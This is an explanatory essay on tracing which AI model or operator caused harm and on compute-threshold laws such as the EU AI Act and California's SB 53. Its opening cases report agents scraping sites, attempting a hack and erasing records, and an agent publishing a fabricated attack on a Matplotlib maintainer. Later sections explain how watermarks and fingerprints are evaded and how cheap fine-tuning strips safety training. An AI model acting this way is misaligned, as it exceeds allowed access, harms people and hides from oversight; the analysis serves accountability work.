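Transluce was less sure about another case. On June 17, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department website and made a crude attempt to hack it. The data they wanted seemed to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark. This suggests what task the agents were doing, but many companies could run the same benchmark. Transluce did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", though the tactics were consistent with that attribution, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026).

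Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the forensics company Asymmetric Security attributed activity on 55 websites to OpenAI's agents within days of starting its investigation. The company also found evidence that the agents had used unusual tactics to erase records. Сизов (2026) points out in *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти* that the speed of such investigations raises the question of when OpenAI should have known. Outsiders needed weeks at most, although they already knew roughly what to look for.

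### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh writes that the agent researched his past work and personal information and presented invented details as facts.

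It was easy to tell that AI was involved in this case because the code was clearly AI-generated and the account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw, a free program for running agents (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*).

Finding out what had happened was much harder. Shambaugh collected the account's public activity on GitHub, where Matplotlib's developers share code, and published the results in a later post, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The account was active for 59 hours without a long break, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software produced most of the activity, but an operator could have given it instructions at any point.

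Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Someone came forward six days after the attack. Shambaugh's next post, also in the AI Incident Database, doesn't mention a key, but the person had published a statement on the agent's blog. The statement is strong evidence that the person controlled the blog, though it doesn't reveal their name.

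The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they had run OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and switched among several models from several providers, so that no company saw everything the agent did. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication. When the agent mentioned comments on its work, they usually told it to respond without checking with them first.

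Almost none of this was confirmed. The operator didn't name the models in their account, and Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond GitHub's. His own estimate, as a well-informed victim, was a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person had only pretended to be an agent.

It is also unclear whose choices mattered most. OpenClaw agents have a text file that describes their personality, and the default version includes an instruction for the agent to revise it. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to "stand down". The operator said they didn't know when some of the lines had been added or changed. The model's developer, OpenClaw's creators, the operator and the agent's own edits could all have contributed.

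Some or all of the models in this case may have been hosted, though it is often taken as a warning about local models. If so, several providers may each have had part of the record, but nobody outside knew which providers to ask. Mixing models can therefore prevent attribution even when every request goes through a data center.

### Identifying a model from its behavior

When no logs are available, investigators can look for a fingerprint, a feature that links a model to its ancestor. If they have the model file, they can compare its weights with those of known models. Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, usually changes the weights only slightly, so the resemblance remains. Distillation normally removes it, because it trains a separate student model with its own weights.

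Investigators who can only send prompts to a model can compare its answers with those of the model they suspect it was derived from. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena tested this on more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). Their method checks whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. It found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. However, the largest models tested had only 4 billion parameters.

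*LLMmap* (Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to identify the model behind an agent that is still online, using the agent's answers to as few as eight questions. The method distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. Someone could have tried it on MJ Rathbun, which was still replying to comments, but the result would have applied only to the model it was using at that moment.

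Investigators often have only the text. Sun and colleagues, in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), trained a classifier to tell which of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek had written a passage, and it was right 97.1% of the time. But every passage in the test came from one of those five. If 40 of 100 suspicious posts came from other models, a classifier forced to choose among the five would get all 40 wrong, and its overall accuracy would fall to about 58%.

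A distilled model can also be correctly traced to two developers. The weights of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen3-8B should point to Alibaba, while its style of reasoning may point to DeepSeek. If the model caused harm, investigators would have to find out whether the fault came from the base model, the teacher model's answers or a later user's changes.

### Watermarks and stored answers

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds as a model writes. In a method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023), a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each new token, and the software makes green ones more likely. Someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens and calculate

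z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. About 3 in every 100,000 ordinary texts would have a z above 4 by chance.

Suppose γ is one half and a watermarked model picks green tokens 75% of the time. A 200-token answer would have about 150 green tokens, for a z of 7.1. If another model rewrote half of the text, about 125 green tokens would remain, z would fall to 3.5 and the test would miss the watermark. The test can tolerate more rewriting in longer texts. MJ Rathbun's 1,100-word post was probably about 1,500 tokens long, so z would be about 4.8 even if a quarter of it were watermarked.

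But the test works only for someone who has the right secret rule, and only if the model's provider added a watermark. People who run a model themselves can leave it out. Developers can try to train a watermark into the weights, but *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary text can remove it.

Watermarks can survive distillation. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and colleagues, 2024) found that a student model could show clear traces of its teacher's watermark even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. These traces would help a company prove that someone had copied its model, but they wouldn't identify who was running the copy.

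A provider that stores its model's answers can instead search them for a suspicious text. Krishna and colleagues tested this in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (2023), using a database of 15 million answers. The search found 80% to 97% of paraphrased answers while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts. A match could also help the provider find the account that requested the answer. The method doesn't work for models run locally, because no provider stores their answers.

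### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier names the operator or provider responsible for an agent. A simple label is easy to fake, so stronger schemes use cryptographic signatures. The agent's software signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against the matching public key. A registry can then link the key to a company or person. Shambaugh's ownership test was an improvised version of this.

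A valid signature is extremely hard to forge without the key, but identifiers could still fail in practice because thieves can steal keys and criminals can run agents without identifiers. Judging how well identifiers would work requires knowing what share of harmful agents have a valid one, and there seems to be no good estimate.

Changes to a model affect these aids differently.

| Aid | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Mixing several models |
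|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | Usually still works | Usually fails to find the teacher | Needs a copy of each model |
| Comparison of answers | Often still works | May point to the teacher | May identify only one of the models |
| Watermark | Can remove one trained into the weights | Can leave traces in the student | Weakens the pattern |
| Agent identifier | No effect | Doesn't pass to the student | Can cover the whole agent without naming its models |

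Of these aids, only identifiers lead directly to an operator, and they work the same way for local and hosted models. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and their owners traceable, and that require platforms to enforce them. For instance, GitHub could require a registered owner for every agent account without knowing which model the agent used. This would also reduce anonymity for harmless operators.

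### Why incident counts favor unseen models

Public databases record what reporters and victims can find out. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Matplotlib case, *Incident 1373*, lists an "Unknown large language model" and an unknown deployer. It names OpenClaw and Moltbook as the alleged developers, although OpenClaw is agent software and Moltbook is a social network. It also lists Matplotlib and GitHub among the implicated AI systems, though neither is an AI system. Four of the entry's six reports are posts by Shambaugh, the victim, and a fifth is a notice retracting a news article. If Shambaugh had been less skilled or less persistent, there might have been almost nothing to record.

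Mandatory reports identify the model more reliably, because the legal duty to report usually falls on a company that knows what it was running. But they cover only the incidents that company notices. Car crash reports show how this can make a company with better records look more dangerous. In June 2022, the US road safety agency published its first reports of crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and Teslas accounted for 273 of the 392. The agency warned that the counts weren't comparable, partly because some carmakers receive crash data directly from their cars while others have to wait for complaints.

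The same bias would distort AI statistics if people switched to models whose use isn't logged. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful incidents a year, and investigators trace half of those involving hosted models but only 5% of those involving local ones.

| | Actual hosted | Actual local | Traced hosted | Traced local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a shift | 800 | 200 | 400 | 10 |
| After a shift | 500 | 500 | 250 | 25 |

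The number of traced incidents falls by a third, from 410 to 275, even though the amount of harm stays the same. Local models cause half of the incidents after the shift but account for only 9% of the traced ones. If a government relied on these counts, it might conclude that AI had become safer and that the government should keep concentrating on the large providers.

Press coverage can add to the bias. Smalley wrote that Asymmetric started its investigation after reports that OpenAI's agents hacked the US Education Department, but Transluce had described a failed attempt and had not confidently attributed it to OpenAI. The attribution may be right, since Сизов cites a New York Times report that the department was among the targets of OpenAI's agents. But once a company has confirmed one incident, investigators and journalists can attach its name to similar ones, while a developer that confirms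 nothing may be missing from the statistics.

Databases could reduce the problem by counting incidents with an unknown model separately and recording how investigators identified the model in the rest. Surveys of victims would help even more, because a company can report that an agent attacked its website without knowing where the agent ran.

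## Laws that rest on a few large developers

The legal duty to report AI incidents falls mostly on the developers of the largest models. Lawmakers identify these developers by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which developers have legal duties. The three main thresholds are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training at these thresholds would cost about $300,000, $30 million and $300 million, at the rates used earlier for distillation ($4 an hour for an H100 that reaches 38% of its arithmetic capacity).

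### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The duties fall on a model's "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company can be a provider even if it never runs the model for anyone.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however much computation its training took. The guidelines aren't binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

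In the first tier, a developer must document the model for the authorities, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The second tier is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs here if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A developer can try to show that its model isn't among the most advanced, but good safeguards don't qualify a model for an exemption. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

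Open-weight developers get a partial exemption. If the license is free and open source and the model has no systemic risk, they don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The Commission rejects licenses with restrictions that start at a certain scale of use, so Kimi K3's license, which has a $20 million revenue clause, would probably not qualify.

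Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a developer to recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would work well for a hosted model but would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where the EU was affected and what they changed afterward. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much computation they used. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that used just over 10^25.

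### State and federal law in the United States

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has a higher threshold. It covers "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a short report with each new model. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

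| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 operations, with lighter duties from about 10^23 | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Open weights | Partly exempt if the model has no systemic risk | No exemption |
| Modified models | The modifier takes on duties if it uses more than a third of the original computation | The original training and later modifications both count |
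| Incident reports | Serious incidents, for models with systemic risk | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California's penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold also has duties, but the bill sets no fine for ignoring them.

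SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes deaths or injuries after a loss of control or a theft of model weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. From what is publicly known, OpenAI's Medicare breach probably wouldn't qualify. If it had, OpenAI would have missed the 15-day deadline, because it took 29 days to write to the Australian agency after documenting the breach. The 54 days before it documented the breach would have been legal, since the deadline runs only from when the developer discovers the incident. The report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to Australia.

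New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said it set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Congress has been slower. In July 2026, two Republican representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits, incident reports and other duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators wanted to go further and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Their draft would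 also override state AI laws, which could include SB 53.

### Does the teacher's computation count?

The small model that DeepSeek made from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B is a good test of these thresholds. Training Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, at six operations per parameter per token (6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12)). The other figures below use the earlier estimate of 800,000 training samples of 750 tokens each.

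| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Alibaba trains Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek trains the teacher, R1-0528 | about 5 × 10^24 |
| The teacher writes its answers | between 4 × 10^19 and 8 × 10^20 |
| DeepSeek trains the student on the answers | 3 × 10^19 |

Excluding the teacher's training, the student's compute is about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. That is 17 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, but only about a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a fiftieth of California's threshold.

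When a developer checks whether its model has reached 10^25 floating-point operations, the guidelines let it leave out the training of a distillation teacher. It must count the training of any weights it started from and the computation used to generate answers that aren't public, including those it discarded. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says instead that the original model's computation counts for distilled versions. The guidelines are explicit on this point, so the blog is probably wrong.

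In this example, counting the teacher's computation makes no difference to the second tier, because the student and teacher together took about 7 × 10^24 operations, still below 10^25. If the teacher had been a frontier model trained with 10^26 operations, counting it would move the same 8-billion-parameter student from well below the systemic-risk threshold to ten times the threshold. A practical reason not to count the teacher is that someone who trained a tiny model on a few thousand of Claude's answers could otherwise end up with the same duties as Anthropic. But excluding it leaves much of the computation behind a small model's abilities out of the model's official figure.

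SB 53 doesn't mention teacher models. It counts the original training and any later modifications of "a preceding foundation model". A student model has its own weights and isn't a modified copy of its teacher, so the teacher's training probably doesn't count there either. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's 622 GPU-hours would have cost about $2,500, far below that threshold.

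Small models are also very unlikely to reach the thresholds through ordinary training. The table shows how much training text each model would need to reach them. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the calculation uses only active parameters.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 208 trillion | 2,080 trillion |
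| Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 420 trillion |

If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B, that training would have taken about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data could have pushed the total above it. Some of the largest open-weight models may be close to the EU's threshold and far below California's.

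### A company that adapts the model

Now suppose a European insurer downloads DeepSeek's student, fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of its own letters and runs it on employees' laptops.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For Qwen3-8B, that limit is about 5.8 × 10^23 operations. DeepSeek's training of the student used 1/20,000 of that amount, and the insurer's fine-tuning, at 2.4 × 10^18 operations, uses 1/240,000. A company that exceeded the limit would have to document only its own changes if the model had no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the high limit as a way to spare most companies that adapt models.

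| Step | Duties under the EU AI Act | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba publishes Qwen3-8B | Copyright policy and data summary, by August 2027 | None for this model |
| DeepSeek publishes the student | Probably none | None for this model |
| The insurer fine-tunes it | None for the model | None |
| Employees draft letters with it | None for the model | None |
| Customers use it as a chatbot | Tell customers that they are talking to an AI | None |
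| The insurer sets life insurance prices with it | Rules for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | None |

Alibaba has until 2027 to meet the duties for general-purpose models because it released Qwen3-8B in the spring of 2025, before those duties began. The chatbot rule has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses were due to start then too, but the EU postponed them in May, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Once they start, an insurer will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before pricing life insurance this way.

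The insurer's remaining duties depend on how it uses the model and would be the same if the model ran in a data center. Data protection, insurance and liability laws still apply. Gomes notes that companies that deploy modified models can be liable under the EU's new product liability directive. But until the high-risk rules take effect, neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would require anyone in this chain to report serious harm caused by the model.

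Some developers may try to avoid European duties by excluding the EU from their licenses. If Alibaba had clearly done so and the insurer had still built the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission would treat the insurer as the model's provider. The insurer would then have to provide a summary of training data it had never seen.

The one-third rule works worst for changes that make a model more dangerous. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 tokens would take about 10^15 operations, and the limit is nearly 500 million times higher. The Commission calls the limit "indicative", and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could perhaps act against someone who published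 a dangerous version of a very large model, but it would first have to find that person. For a small model, the penalty would be a duty to write documentation.

### The case that thresholds still work

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown give the best argument for laws that focus on the largest developers. As chips and algorithms improve, more people can afford to train a model with any given ability. But the biggest spenders benefit from the same improvements, so they can reach new abilities first. If some of those abilities are dangerous, testing the largest models would reveal them while only a few companies had them. Governments would then have time to prepare before the abilities spread.

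Thresholds are also practical. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, but nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. The Commission calls computation an imperfect measure but the most suitable one at present. Very few companies can spend $300 million on a training run, so a small agency can keep track of them.

The argument works for some abilities but not others. It fits long, complicated cyberattacks well, because they need a model that stays reliable over hundreds of steps. It doesn't fit fake abuse images, since making them never required a frontier model. It may not fit the software exploit behind the June suspension of Fable 5 either, because Anthropic reported that cheaper models could write it too.

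The argument also depends on enough time passing between discovery and spread, but models for consumer hardware trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months. A software company can fix a vulnerability in that time, and a bank can change its procedures. Lawmakers and standards bodies are much slower. The Commission asked for technical standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and the first came out in October 2026. That took 41 months, several times longer than the lag.

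Even incident reports may come too late to warn the public, because SB 53 keeps them out of public records. The state can share them with other agencies, but the public gets only an anonymous yearly summary, starting in January 2027. If a developer discovers a new ability in a model in February, models that run on laptops could have it by the time the next summary appears.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for algorithms (2.8-fold a year), a developer could reproduce an ability that first took 10^26 operations with 10^25 after about 2.2 years. The Commission can adjust its threshold, and California has to review its definitions every year. But both laws aim to keep up with the frontier. The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and California's review is meant to ensure that "frontier model"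 still describes models at the frontier. If a model that runs on a laptop in 2027 can do what worried regulators about the best model of 2026, it may not count as advanced, though the ability would be just as dangerous and far more people would have it. In SB 53, California's legislators found that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

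### Thinking longer in place of training more

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, attacks thresholds from another direction. A model can often improve its answer by reasoning for longer or making more attempts, and none of that work counts as training. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, offers this rule of thumb:

Effective training computation = actual training computation × (increase in inference)^0.7

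With 10,000 times as much inference, a model trained with 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. By the same rule, Qwen3-8B would need about 12 times as much inference to match a model at the EU threshold and about 330 times as much to match one at California's. The M4 Max laptop could run Qwen3-8B at about 55 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would normally take 9 seconds. It would take just under two minutes with 12 times as much inference and 50 minutes with 330 times as much. On these numbers, someone with a good laptop who is willing to wait could match the performance of a model at either threshold on a few important questions.

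This is almost certainly too optimistic about small models. Ord points out that many methods eventually stop improving, however much inference they get. The evidence on voting and repeated attempts supports this, and longer reasoning can't supply facts that a model never learned. The rule is most plausible where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and, unfortunately, some of the work of finding software vulnerabilities.

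Frontier models can reason for longer too, so extra inference doesn't let a small model catch up with the current frontier. Extra inference still matters for legal thresholds because they are fixed numbers. It can let a small model do things that lawmakers expected only from models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, even if that model remains far behind the best systems.

Ord also sees a benefit if good answers need a lot of inference. Open weights would then be less useful to criminals, because whoever runs the model has to pay for the inference. An attacker who wanted answers about a thousand targets, each taking 50 minutes to generate, would need about five weeks on one laptop working on one answer at a time. Finishing in a day would take dozens of laptops or a rented cluster, and the cluster's owner can ask who is renting it.

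Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. That would cover Qwen3-8B, but the boundary would be less clear. A new rule for developers also wouldn't affect the copies already on people's machines.

### Who else a law could bind

| Who the rule binds | What it could add | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Applies wherever the model runs | People whom nobody can identify |
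| Cloud hosts | Could notice large-scale use of open-weight models | Laptops, private servers and hosts abroad |
| Model repositories | Could test files and remove dangerous ones | Downloaded copies and other websites |
| Whole companies | Covers a large developer's small and internal models | Small developers |
| Likely victims | Works against any model | Organizations that can't afford better security |

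Rules for operators suit businesses like the insurer, which regulators can find and penalize. The EU's high-risk rules already apply partly to operators. Such rules would do little against an anonymous operator like MJ Rathbun's unless websites also required agents to have identifiable owners.

Cloud hosts may be the most useful group to add to these laws for preventing serious attacks. Large open-weight models don't fit on laptops, and small ones need a lot of inference to do difficult work. Requiring cloud hosts to verify big customers and report suspicious use would cover much of the AI use that involves neither closed models nor home computers. It would also reduce privacy for legitimate customers, and some attackers would move to countries without the rule.

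Under the EU guidelines, the company that uploads a model is responsible for it, not the repository. Requiring repositories to test the models they publish might be affordable. Hugging Face had more than two million public models in 2025, according to Gomes, and testing each one for an hour on a single rented H100 would cost about $8 million, though the largest models need many chips. But even if a model passes every test, someone can download it and remove its safeguards within minutes.

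Company-wide rules apply to everything a large developer does. SB 53 partly takes this approach, with a revenue test and required reports on internal use. Such rules could cover an incident like the Medicare breach, which involved a model that OpenAI was running internally. They depend even more than compute thresholds do on dangerous work staying inside large firms.

A government could also restrict open weights themselves. The main objection, from Gomes, is that this would push people toward systems that authorities can't see, such as those running on smuggled chips or on hosts beyond Western regulation. He cites as evidence a US case against a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months. He expects fewer people to switch to such systems if governments also offer monitored and subsidized access. He also wants checks built into chips and an international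 body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

One reply is that the smuggling case concerns chips, which a buyer can't copy. It shows that people will break rules to get AI hardware, but it doesn't show how many would break a rule on model weights or how dangerous those people would be. Another reply is that a delay can be valuable even if it stops nobody permanently. A government can lift a mistaken restriction, but no one can take back weights once they are published. Holding back one unusually dangerous model for six months would give defenders that much more time, the benefit Pilz, Heim and Brown hope for. Gomes's argument is stronger against banning models that are already public, because only law-abiding users would give up their copies.

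Pilz, Heim and Brown also recommend preparing for a world in which dangerous abilities are widespread. This means fixing software faster, verifying payments and protecting public databases. A bank that confirms every large transfer through a known phone number is harder to defraud by email, whether the email was written by Claude, a model on a laptop or a person. These defenses work without a threshold or any knowledge of who ran which model. But hospitals, small firms and public agencies that had no part in releasing the models have to pay for them.
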